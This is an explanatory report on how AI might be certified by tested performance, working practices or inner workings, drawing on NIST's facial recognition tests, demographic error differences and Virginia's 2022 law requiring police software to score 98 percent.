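# Certifying AI by Tested Performance or by Internal Process: What Facial Recognition Shows for Frontier AI

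## Three things a certifier can check: results, working practices and inner workings

Certification is a formal finding, by a body others rely on, that a product or organisation meets a stated requirement. Aircraft, medicines and electrical plugs all go through some form of it, and governments are now deciding what form it should take for artificial intelligence (AI). The question is most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Facial recognition software, which compares photographs of faces to judge whether they show the same person, is an older and much narrower kind of AI. For two decades, public bodies have relied largely on accuracy tests when buying and overseeing it, and their experience helps show what such tests achieve and miss.

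Suppose a police department is about to buy a program that compares a still from a shop's camera with a database of arrest photographs and returns the closest matches. One certifier might run the program on photographs of people whose identities it already knows and publish how often, at a given setting, the program pointed to the wrong person. Another might examine records of how the developer collected and labelled its training photographs and how the department checks a result before anyone makes an arrest. A third might try to explain how the program arrives at a match, for example, whether it compares eyes and jaws or treats two people in similar glasses as one. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, lists similar thick-framed glasses among the causes of false matches, though such effects are less common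 in recent software.

All three kinds of evidence exist, but in unequal amounts. Error rates are the most familiar. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was revising its digital identity guidance to tighten the limit for biometric checks from one false match in 1,000 to one in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. Records of use appear in court cases. When New Jersey prosecuted Tybear Miles, it gave him the police report of the face recognition search, the Instagram photograph used in the search and the list of candidates it returned, according to the State of New Jersey's *Appellant's Response to Amicus Brief* (2026). Accounts of the computation are rarer and come mostly from research. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues,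 2025) describes a matcher that scores two faces by adding up scores for small patches of the image, so a reader can see how much each patch contributed.

A defendant may well want all of this. Lawyers for Francisco Arteaga, whom New Jersey police charged over a robbery after facial recognition software picked him out, asked for the software's error rates, its source code and the qualifications of the analyst who ran the search (Route Fifty, *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency*, 2024). Courts do not have to treat these requests alike. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), the Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld part of a lower court's ruling on disclosure but reversed it for proprietary material such as source code. The court left open whether such material must be disclosed, because the record on the software's reliability was thin and Miles could not yet know whether he needed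 the code.

Each kind of evidence has a matching kind of rule. A performance standard governs measured results and lets the developer choose how to reach them. A process requirement governs what people and organisations do when they build, check or use a system. A mechanism requirement governs how the system computes its outputs.

The phrase "internal process" can refer to either process requirements or mechanism requirements. To a lawyer or an auditor, it suggests a company's procedures. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) lists "process-based" among the names that other scholars had given to rules about how firms manage themselves. To a machine-learning researcher, the same phrase suggests the computation inside the model. A developer can follow flawless procedures and still train a matcher that relies on glasses without anyone in the firm knowing. Even if researchers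 fully understood a matcher's computation, a police force could still arrest people on its output alone. "Performance-based" is ambiguous too. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) found regulators using it for rules that require firms to run management programmes and analyse their risks but set no level of performance.

### When each kind of rule suits a problem

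Coglianese and Lazer, a legal scholar and a political scientist, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Management rules apply to planning, technology rules to action, and performance rules to output. For a meat plant, the government could require the plant to write and follow its own safety plan (management), require a particular kind of refrigeration (technology), or limit the Salmonella in the finished product (performance). American food regulators mainly chose the safety plan. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a plant must identify what could go wrong at each stage, find the points where it can control the danger, set and monitor a limit at each, and correct and record any breach.

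The choice between the three depends on cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that any of them would work if research, monitoring and enforcement cost nothing, because the government could write an infinitely detailed technology rule or calculate the exact penalty for every harm. In practice, firms usually know more than the government about how to reach a public goal but have too little reason to pursue it. Which rule makes best use of that knowledge depends on whether the government can measure results cheaply, and on whether most firms work in similar ways and their technology is fairly stable.

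| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Government can measure results cheaply** | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| **Measuring results is costly or impossible** | Technology rules | Management rules |

Food safety belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table because laboratory results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant, contamination varies within a single batch, and processors work in different ways. Coglianese and Lazer present the table as a guide "all other things being equal", and allow that good management rules may sometimes work better than the available technology even in a uniform industry.

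Management rules suit cases where results are hard to measure and firms differ, but the same conditions make it hard for an inspector to judge what good management is. A firm's expertise is most valuable for finding hidden hazards, which are also the ones it can most easily leave out of its plan. Private auditors can relieve an overstretched agency, but they have some reason to be lenient because the firms pay them. Early American results were mixed. After the Department of Agriculture's rules took effect, it found Salmonella around 10 to 60 percent less often, depending on the product. Yet when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, 44 had significant violations, nearly always because their hazard analysis was incomplete. Either an imperfect plan is a good deal better than none, or something else was reducing contamination at the same time. Coglianese and Lazer caution that their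 before-and-after figures cannot establish which explanation is right.

A laboratory can easily measure a face-matching algorithm's errors if it has enough labelled photographs. Measuring errors in police work is harder, because officers often have no independent way of knowing who is in the picture. The technology is also changing quickly, and the National Academies describe error rates at one developer falling by about half each year. Coglianese and Lazer allow for different rules on different parts of one problem, and their reasoning would favour performance rules for the software and management rules for its users. Coglianese and Colton Crum have since proposed management-based regulation for AI in general.

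Mechanism requirements have no category of their own, but they are closest to technology standards. Coglianese and Lazer explain that, for a consumer product, a performance standard sets tests the product must pass, while a technology standard specifies design features that the regulator expects to make it safe. A law requiring every face matcher to add up patch scores would be a technology standard in this sense. It would also have the usual faults of such standards, fixing one method in place and weakening the incentive to look for a better one.

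The comparison is loose, however, because an inspector can see whether a factory has installed a valve, while what a modern face matcher has learned from its training photographs is stored in a mass of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Even full source code would explain only part of a match. Researchers can still probe the finished system from outside. *Found in Translation* (2025) describes a method that covers parts of a face, measures how far the similarity score moves, and maps the features that mattered. In one pair, the two people differed around the nose and lower lip, but the model treated the upper parts of their faces as similar, which accounted for a score of 0.47. Such maps are informative, but Ozturk and colleagues point out that researchers lack reliable measures of whether after-the-fact explanations match a model's actual reasoning.

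They therefore built the explanation into the matcher. With patches a quarter of the image's width, its accuracy was competitive with other systems', and with patches half the width, it was more accurate than the best of them. This suggests that a more transparent design need not reduce accuracy, at least for comparing two photographs. But the patch scores still show only where two faces resemble each other, not why the network gave a particular patch a high score.

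A technology rule prescribes a design, but a mechanism requirement could instead forbid a property, such as any reliance on glasses or on the background of a photograph, and let the developer decide how to comply. It would then work more like a performance standard for the model's inner workings, and a regulator could enforce it only if someone could measure the property.

### The case for and against performance standards

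In 2002 officials from a dozen US agencies met academic researchers in Washington to compare their experience of performance standards. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises the discussion. The main attraction is flexibility, because a firm that has to reach a result can look for the cheapest way to do so and can adopt a new technology without waiting for the government to rewrite the rule. Participants also valued performance standards for a subtler reason, which is that they make the regulator state what it wants to achieve. A rule that prescribes a technology can instead act as a "fig leaf", since nobody may know how much safety the technology actually delivers.

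How much freedom a firm gets depends on how the regulator words the standard. A regulator might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them three feet from the track. The first wording leaves more to the judgement of the railway and the inspector. The second is easy to check but may not prevent the hazard. A regulator writing a standard for face matching could likewise require a system to be "accurate enough for police use" or set a numerical limit on its errors on a specified set of photographs.

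Most of the difficulties are problems of measurement. Regulators can monitor a smokestack continuously, but serious nuclear accidents are too rare for them to observe a plant's safety in the same way, so they use models to predict how the plant would perform. One participant worried that relying on models invites "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms present their models and data so that a favoured design looks safe. The problem is milder for face matching, because the software makes enough mistakes in a large test for testers to count them. It is much more serious where the feared outcome is a catastrophe that has never happened.

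Other objections concern what firms do with their freedom. Some small firms would rather follow an instruction than pay to work out their own solution. A firm that has met the target has no incentive to improve further, and its chosen method may create a new danger that the target does not cover. Coglianese developed this last point in his essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* for The Regulatory Review. Early US tests of car air bags used crash dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers passed the tests, but it later became apparent that the bags put children and smaller adults at additional risk. Coglianese also warns of firms that meet the letter of a test while defeating its purpose, and of fraud, as when Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years.

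The air bag case is directly relevant to facial recognition because any accuracy test uses a particular set of photographs. If the people, lighting or cameras differ from those the police will encounter, a good score is weak evidence that the system will perform well in use.

None of this shows that another kind of rule would do better. Coglianese and Nash searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world for a systematic study comparing performance standards with the alternatives, but found none. Many of the workshop's participants favoured combining performance standards with other kinds of rule. US passenger trains, for example, must be designed so that parts of each car absorb the force of a crash, and must also absorb a set amount of that force in tests.

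### How face matching works

The measurements in a performance standard for facial recognition depend on a few steps inside the software. A detector finds the face in a photograph, and the program crops and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A neural network then turns the square into a list of numbers called a template. Training uses many photographs of each of a large number of people, and teaches the network to give similar templates to pictures of the same person and dissimilar ones to pictures of different people, whatever the lighting, angle or expression.

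A comparator takes two templates and produces a similarity score. Developers generally keep the method secret, according to the National Academies, but it usually treats each template as a point or direction in a space of many dimensions and measures how close the two are. One common choice is the angle between them. For templates *a* and *b*, the cosine of that angle is

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

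which comes closer to 1 as the two directions converge.

No standard governs what the similarity scores from facial recognition products mean. One developer may use a scale from 0 to 1, another from 0 to 19,000, and another from 0.6 to 0.9. A score of 0.9 from one product therefore cannot be compared with 0.9 from another, and it does not mean a 90 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. A low score may come from two different people, or from the same person photographed by a badly focused camera.

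The system's owner chooses a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. In one-to-one verification, as when a phone checks its owner's face, the software compares a new photograph with the one on file for a claimed identity. It can wrongly reject the right person (a false negative) or wrongly accept someone else (a false positive). In a one-to-many search, the software compares a photograph of an unknown person, the probe image, with a whole database, which may not include that person.

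Two rates describe how well such a search works:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone.

An invented example shows how they move together. A tester runs ten searches. Five are for people in the database, and the right person comes top each time, with scores of 0.91, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.52. The other five are for people not in the database, so the top match is always a stranger, with scores of 0.71, 0.63, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.40.

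| Match threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 0 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The software is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 lets its owner find every person in the database, but also returns a stranger's name in three of the five searches that should have returned nobody. A vendor could truthfully advertise either 40 or 100 percent, so testers who compare products first adjust each one to the same false positive rate, perhaps 1 in 10,000, and then record how many true matches it misses. If a performance standard covers only one of these rates, a developer can easily meet it by changing the threshold.

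A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, so its owner may need a higher threshold to keep false positives at the same level. The increase in threshold is usually small, just as the tallest person among 10,000 is not much taller than the tallest among 1,000. Identical twins are an exception, because current software cannot tell them apart at any useful threshold.

Criminal investigators commonly run the kind of search shown in the bottom row of the table. They set the threshold to zero and ask for a fixed number of the most similar faces. The software therefore returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database, and its false positive identification rate is 100 percent by design. A human reviewer then decides whether any candidate is the right person. When NIST ran one heavily blurred photograph against a database of 12 million people, most algorithms failed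 to find the right person, one placed them 16th and another 42nd. A correct match in 16th place may be a useful lead, but a reviewer working down the list would have to rule out 15 strangers first, and may have neither the training nor the time to do it well.

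## The US government's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, according to the journalist Kaye in *This little-known facial-recognition accuracy test has big influence*. The programme was long called the Face Recognition Vendor Test. NIST split it in two in August 2023, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation covers who is in a picture, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other questions, such as the person's age or the quality of the photograph. NIST kept the existing procedures for both.

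### What vendors submit and what NIST does with it

Companies, universities and research institutes anywhere in the world can enter the tests for free. A developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. The 2021 version forbids anonymous entries and says that NIST will publish all results under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without any public record until NIST receives its software. After that, the developer has no right to keep a poor score private.

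Developers send NIST their software as an encrypted, compiled library, a file that a computer can run but that a person can learn little from by reading. The library must respond to a standard set of commands, such as turning a photograph into a template or searching a database for similar faces. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the next steps. NIST checks that the library gives the same outputs on NIST's machines as on the developer's, and then that it runs fast enough. If the library passes both checks, NIST carries out the full evaluation and publishes a report.

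During the evaluation, the software may not contact a server or learn from the photographs it processes. If NIST detects software trying to open an outside connection, it stops all tests for the organisation that submitted it and deletes that organisation's reports. The ban on learning matches ordinary use, because customers almost always run this kind of software as the vendor delivered it.

NIST can observe only what goes into the library and what comes out. It records similarity scores, lists of candidates, processing times and template sizes, but the contents of a template are in the developer's private format. Patrick Grother, the scientist who leads the tests, told Kaye that NIST does not require source code or training data. NIST (2019) found that templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, and inferred that developers were using a variety of methods. A test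 of this kind can reveal little more than this about how the software works. It cannot show whether a developer checked its training photographs, or whether a matcher relies on glasses.

The test photographs are secret, so developers cannot train or practise on them. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes the collections used in the 2018 tests. The main one held 26.6 million police mugshots of 12.3 million people. The others held 3.2 million webcam pictures, 2.5 million pictures by press and amateur photographers, and 90,000 faces cut from surveillance-style video. The press and amateur pictures are a partial exception to the secrecy, because they come from the internet and a developer may already have some of them without knowing it.

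A developer could still learn about a secret collection indirectly, by submitting many slightly different versions of its software and keeping whichever scored best. NIST therefore accepts only one entry from each developer every four months. It updates its report whenever a new algorithm completes the test, listing the results alongside those of competing algorithms. The report gives each algorithm's speed, memory use and error rates, both for whole collections and for particular groups of people and types of image.

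NIST does not set a pass mark. In the June slides *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes the benchmarks as measures of absolute and relative performance, not as certification or procurement. Under the agreement, a developer that uses its results must state that they "do not constitute an endorsement" by NIST. Buyers and legislators have set pass marks instead. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* calls a NIST evaluation "table stakes", or an explicit requirement, for many public and private contracts, and Virginia law requires a minimum NIST score for police software.

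Vendors also have an incentive to present a ranking as a certificate. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest search tests. It added that its "top tier" result for fairness meant users could be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST's test measures error rates, and a good result does not show that anyone has complied with a regulation.

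### How much accuracy has improved

In June 2018 NIST exactly repeated an October 2013 test in which algorithms searched for mugshots in a database of 1.6 million people. Grother and colleagues compared the most accurate algorithm from each year, and the size of the gain in accuracy depended on how they counted a miss.

| What counted as a miss | Best algorithm, October 2013 | Best algorithm, June 2018 |
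|---|---|---|
| The right person was not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| The right person was not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person did not score above a threshold that limited false positives to 1 search in 1,000 | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Misses fell by a factor of nearly 20 in the first two rows but only about six in the third. The first two rows resemble a police investigation, where a person looks through the candidates, while the third resembles a system that raises an alarm by itself. When NIST enlarged the database to 12 million people and kept the same limit on false positives, even leading algorithms missed the right person in 10 to 16 percent of searches. In many of those searches the right person ranked first, but with a score too low to distinguish from a stranger's.

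Between 2010 and 2013, most developers reduced their errors by only about 10 percent. The later gains came from deep neural networks, which replaced older methods across the industry. By 2018, at least 28 developers had surpassed the best algorithm of 2013. But error rates in any given scenario ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50 percent, so a buyer who knew only that face recognition had become very accurate might still have chosen a poor product.

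Algorithms submitted in late 2018 did better again. NIST reported that, with several photographs of each person in the 12-million-person database, the two best algorithms left the right person out of the top 50 candidates in fewer than 0.1 percent of searches. Errors had fallen about a hundredfold since 2010. NIST called this "close to perfect recognition", but rejected the conclusion that face recognition from frontal photographs was solved, partly because many algorithms made far more errors.

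Errors in mugshot searches continued to fall, by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a Federation of American Scientists policy report that analyses NIST's published results. By 2025, the best algorithm missed about one match in 2,000 in a database of 1.6 million, at a threshold that produced a false positive in about one search in 300. In one-to-one comparisons of mugshots, the best algorithm as of 30 March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 while allowing one false match in a million. More typical products are less accurate. In NIST's March 2026 update, the newcomer Iris ID ranked 112th among more than 350 algorithms in its best category, missing about 1.1 percent of matches between border photographs at the same rate of one false match in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts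 in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Grother illustrated the state of the technology in June 2026 with pictures of himself. He placed a 2004 portrait in a database with 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with other photographs. They ranked him first, with high scores, even from a photograph in heavy shadow and one in full profile. A few pictures still caused trouble. A search with one did not place him in the top 50, and only one algorithm found him from another, in 15th place. Grother lists very poor image quality, long gaps between photographs, injuries and children's faces as the main remaining sources of error.

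### Gender Shades and the 2019 study of group differences

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades*, an outside audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018, did the most to publicise this. They tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph and found that it did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, whose software they tested, quickly improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

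*Gender Shades* tested software that classifies a single face by gender, which works differently from face recognition software, which compares two faces. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people had widely cited such studies as evidence against face recognition, but also list the studies among the reasons for their own work. NIST had been reporting some group differences in one-to-one matching since 2017, using smaller sets of photographs. Buolamwini told Kaye that NIST's benchmarks were "gold standards for the industry", but criticised its 2018 search tests for reporting performance only in aggregate. By then, NIST was preparing a separate report on demographics.

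That report, NISTIR 8280, appeared in December 2019. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from four government sources: mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the others, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute, limiting the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

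The tests applied one threshold to everybody. Academic studies often adjust the threshold so that every group has the same false positive rate, then compare how many true matches the software misses. But almost all real systems use a single fixed threshold, and the adjustment hides the differences in false positives between groups that a fixed threshold would produce.

The main finding was that error rates differed between demographic groups. False positive rates commonly varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually varied by less than a factor of three. With the good-quality immigration photographs, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. With mugshots, they were most common for American Indians, and also elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had two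 to five times as many false positives as men in one-to-one comparisons, and children and older people had more than middle-aged adults.

Several algorithms from Chinese developers reversed part of this pattern, with low false positive rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the difference comes at least partly from the training photographs rather than from anything fixed about the faces. However, NIST did not see the training data or try to establish causes.

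Missed matches followed a different pattern, which depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, algorithms missed Black people least often. In border photographs, they tended to miss people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often than others. The researchers attribute this change to image quality, because mugshots are taken with a standard set-up designed to photograph people of all races well, and border photographs are not. An agency therefore cannot assume that a group difference measured on one type of photograph will be the same on another.

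The best search algorithms were an important exception. Some developers, including Idemia, supplied one-to-many algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NEC's algorithm, which was on many measures the most accurate NIST had tested, also stood out. Unlike a one-to-one algorithm, a search algorithm has access to the whole database, which a developer can use to even out the scores. These results undermined the claim that face recognition inevitably produces more false positives for some groups than for others. They also meant that a buyer needed to know how its own algorithm had performed, since an average across 189 algorithms would not show how any particular one did.

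Grother and colleagues observed that nobody had formally specified how large a difference between groups was tolerable in any biometric application. They could report that one group's false positive rate was 50 times another's, but had no agreed standard for calling that a failure.

### How to express a group difference as one number

Anyone setting such a limit must first decide what to measure. NIST addressed this in July 2022 in a follow-up, Interagency Report 8429, on summarising demographic differentials. Its web page *FRTE Demographics* now gives several summary measures side by side for one-to-one algorithms. To see why the choice matters, suppose an algorithm has false match rates of 1, 2 and 9 in 100,000 for three groups.

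- The ratio of the worst rate to the best is 9 / 1 = 9.
- The ratio of the worst rate to the ordinary average is 9 / 4 = 2.25.
- The ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 9, or about 2.6, is roughly 3.4.

Under a law that capped "the disparity" at 3, this algorithm would pass on the second measure and fail on the other two. Halving every error rate would leave all three ratios unchanged, even though the gap between the best and worst groups would shrink from 8 in 100,000 to 4. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same distinction between relative and absolute differences, and argues that relative ones still matter. Errors that are rare on good photographs can become common on bad ones, and the ratio between groups may persist or grow.

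Its analysis of NIST's data from March 2025 found that false match rates differed widely between demographic groups even for the leading algorithms. The most accurate one-to-one algorithm made a false match in about one in 50 comparisons between women over 65 from West Africa, but in only about one in 15,000 between men from Eastern Europe in the 35–50 age group. The first rate was 358 times the second. Across the ten best algorithms, the rate for West Africans was on average about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Women had 4.6 times as many false matches as men, and people over 65 had 2.9 times as many as people aged 20 to 35.

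The figure of 358 needs particular caution because it compares the extremes of many small groups, where estimates are noisy, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the noise worse. Mislabelled photographs may also be more common in some countries, and each one can look like a false match. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the company finds a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. He has a commercial interest, and the Federation gives no data to support his figure. But the two figures may also measure different things, since West Africans and Eastern Europeans are not the groups that most American police forces would compare.

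These are also one-to-one results, and they come from a demanding comparison in which both strangers are of the same sex, age group and region. NIST says the results apply to search algorithms that compare a face one-to-one with everyone in the database and sort the scores. Search algorithms that work differently need a separate test.

### Why the tests were informative

NIST tested whether algorithms could tell if two photographs showed the same person, a question with a right answer that government records usually supply. But when NIST examined the searches that the best algorithms failed in late 2018, it found that some photographs carried the wrong person's name or showed no face. Correcting for these and for profile views reduced one NEC algorithm's miss rate from 0.31 to 0.13 percent, so more than half of its apparent errors were faults in the test. NIST (2021) later removed other unsuitable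 images, such as tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on a wall behind the subject, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. A considerable advantage of this kind of test is that a person could find these faults by looking at the pictures.

The task was also narrow. The software produces a score or a list of candidates, so a tester can count its errors and compare hundreds of products on the same scale. NIST could run enough searches to measure very rare errors. The lowest miss rate in its 2019 report, 0.038 percent, came from 58 misses in 154,549 searches.

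Secrecy and the limit on entries made the scores harder to game. NIST also tested a fixed version of the software, so it did not change between the first search and the last.

NIST published the results repeatedly and named the vendors, so buyers could check a salesman's claim against a public table. Grother told Kaye that vendors "generally have no idea" how their algorithms compare with anyone else's. AFCEA reported the view that a developer who sees a rival do much better may go "back to the drawing board".

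It is harder to say how much of the improvement the tests caused. NIST believes its evaluations have fostered progress, but developers told it that their gains came from deep neural networks, and nobody can observe the same industry without the tests. The record on group differences offers a clue. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that a developer's main incentive in the tests was to reduce missed matches overall, and that NIST planned to start reporting results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. Missed matches have since fallen sharply among the leading developers. The Federation of American Scientists found that relative group differences shrank at some companies but stayed the same or grew at others. One would expect this if vendors worked hardest on what the ranking rewarded, though group differences may also be harder to fix. However, Klare said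 NIST's results had helped his company find and reduce some of these differences.

### Photographs, products and people outside the tests

Most of NIST's photographs are better than the ones police work with. The Federation found that the best mugshot algorithm missed about one match in 30 when searching pictures from an airport-style kiosk against visa photographs, compared with one in 500 for mugshots. Even kiosk pictures are far better than many stills from a shop's camera. The 2019 demographic study used no surveillance or internet images, so its figures for group differences do not cover those kinds of images.

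Bad photographs can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother shows that comparing a very small image, 32 pixels by 24, with a normal one can produce a high similarity score for two different people. False matches also become more frequent as a face turns away from the camera. He describes face recognition as working within a "capture envelope", a range of lighting, angle, sharpness and so on, and warns against using the software on images outside it. An officer with a blurred still may therefore be wrong to take reassurance from a low false positive rate on mugshots.

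A Biometric Update article reported similar complaints from two vendors, Oosto and FaceTec. Oosto argued that the benchmark was poorly suited to judging video surveillance software. FaceTec's product builds a three-dimensional picture of the face from video, and NIST's test does not cover such systems or Apple's Face ID, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*. Both companies would benefit from a test that suited their products, but the gaps they pointed to are real.

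NIST has answered part of this criticism. In the 2019 study, Grother and colleagues replied to a suggestion that results from standard portraits "don't translate to everyday scenarios" by noting that false positives differed between groups even in high-quality images, that their border photographs were of lower quality, and that some agencies had worked to make their real photographs meet the standard. NIST has also tested video separately. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* used footage from places such as a sports arena and a passenger loading area, where most people were unaware of the cameras, and *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* reopened the exercise to developers worldwide. On three-dimensional images, NIST's only answer to developers in 2019 was that it did not expect to run any tests.

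The software that earned a good score may also differ from the software a customer has. NIST accepts prototypes, and an entry need not be on sale or in use anywhere. Even when the vendor sells the tested version, an agency may keep using an older one for years. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily. He advises agencies to write regular upgrades into their contracts. The 2019 study recommended that owners "know their algorithm", if possible by having a laboratory use the owners' own photographs to test the version they run.

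Some products have no score because taking part is voluntary. Kaye reported that Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM did not take part in the 2018 search tests. That year Microsoft, which had done well in the tests, called for a law requiring companies to let third parties test their face recognition services for accuracy and unfair bias.

NIST's face recognition tests also leave out the person who uses the results. Grother and colleagues note that when investigators set the threshold to zero, differences between groups in the algorithm's false positive rate become "immaterial", and the reviewer's skill at judging the candidates matters instead. The studies they cite found that people vary widely at this task and often do it poorly, and that their accuracy depends partly on whether their race and sex match those of the people in the photographs.

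An agency also cannot assume that a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists cites research showing that people miss many of them, because people and software tend to fail on the same difficult pairs of faces. In some experiments, combining the software's judgement with that of a less accurate person gave worse results than using the software alone.

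## Virginia's rule that police software must score 98 percent

NIST publishes scores but leaves others to decide what score is good enough. Virginia's legislators set a minimum in a 2022 law, which expired in July 2026. The law allowed police in the state to use only software that had achieved at least 98 percent "true positives" in a NIST test.

A year earlier, the same legislature had nearly banned police use of facial recognition. According to VPAP (2021), a website that tracks Virginia politics, the 2021 law barred local and campus police from buying or using the technology unless a statute expressly authorised it. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, reported in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) that lawmakers then became concerned about the effect on public safety. It called the replacement the most stringent law in the country on police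 use. Scott Surovell, the state senator who introduced the replacement, told the public television programme VPM News Focal Point that a government needs "really tight standards" before it uses such software to lock people up.

### Four conditions for approval

The act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* (2022), made the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply, responsible for approving software. It set four conditions:

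- NIST had evaluated the software in its Face Recognition Vendor Test.
- The algorithm had a true positive score of 98 percent or more on at least one NIST dataset "relevant to the application".
- It had shown "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender.
- The vendor provided independent assessments and NIST benchmarks every year to confirm that it still complied.

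The first condition is weak by itself because NIST has no pass mark, so even the lowest-ranked algorithm in an evaluation meets it. The second is stricter, but it covers only one of the two error rates that describe a search. The act set no limit on false positives and did not mention a match threshold.

The purchasing office had to fill these gaps. In the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), it told police chiefs that every approved algorithm had reached 98 percent on at least five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or on three of its one-to-many datasets. The heading of its approved list includes "R=1, T=0", which in NIST's search tests means rank one and threshold zero, so the right person must be the top candidate but can have any score.

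Suppose a department runs 1,000 searches with software that scores exactly 98 percent on this measure, and half of the people it is looking for are in the database. In the 500 searches for those people, the software ranks the right person first 490 times and a stranger first 10 times. It also ranks a stranger first in the other 500 searches, because a threshold of zero always returns someone. The software passes, but its first suggestion is wrong in 510 of the 1,000 searches, even if the department's photographs are as good as NIST's.

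The one-to-one route is stricter about false matches, because NIST usually fixes their rate in those tests before it counts the misses. But NIST chose that rate, and neither the act nor the directive specifies one.

How hard it is to reach 98 percent depends heavily on these choices. If only the top candidate counted, the best algorithm in NIST's 2018 test would have passed with 99.8 percent. A limit of one false positive in 1,000 searches would have lowered the best score to 98.4 percent, barely a pass, and with a database of 12 million people even the leading algorithms would have failed.

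The choice of photographs matters as much. Going by the Federation of American Scientists' figures, the best mugshot algorithm would pass easily on mugshots but fail on pictures from an airport-style kiosk. The act required a "relevant" dataset without saying who should judge relevance, or what to do if NIST had no pictures like those from a shop's camera. The directive went further by requiring several datasets, but it did not require any of them to contain poor photographs. Alison Powers, policy director of the agency that oversees Virginia's public defenders, told VPM News that many algorithms do very well at comparing one mugshot with another, but that their accuracy drops significantly when one of the pictures is a blurry surveillance image.

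Neither document gives a number for "minimal" or specifies which errors to compare when judging "performance variations." NIST's 2019 study had found much larger differences between groups in false positives than in missed matches, so an official who looked only at missed matches could call the variations minimal. The list of characteristics also omits age, which affected false positives in the same study.

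The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), which the state uses to train prosecutors and police, misstates the clause as requiring 98 percent true positives "across all demographic groups". That rule would have been stricter than the one the legislature passed, but it would still not have covered false positives.

### Rules on how police use a match

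Most of the act dealt with police conduct. It listed 14 authorised uses, such as identifying a missing person, a dead body or someone an officer reasonably suspected of a crime. Police could not cite a match in an affidavit to show probable cause for a search or arrest warrant, although a court could admit a match as evidence of innocence. They also could not use the software to track an identified person through public places in real time, or build a database of faces from live video.

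Before its first search, a department had to publish a policy at least as strict as the State Police's model policy. The Code of Virginia's section on the State Police, *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, required the model to cover training, record-keeping and how a second examiner would confirm an initial finding. Local departments also had to give their governing body 30 days' written notice before buying a system, unless that body had ordered the purchase. An operator who broke the policy or ran an unauthorised search committed a misdemeanour, and the department had to dismiss anyone who did so twice.

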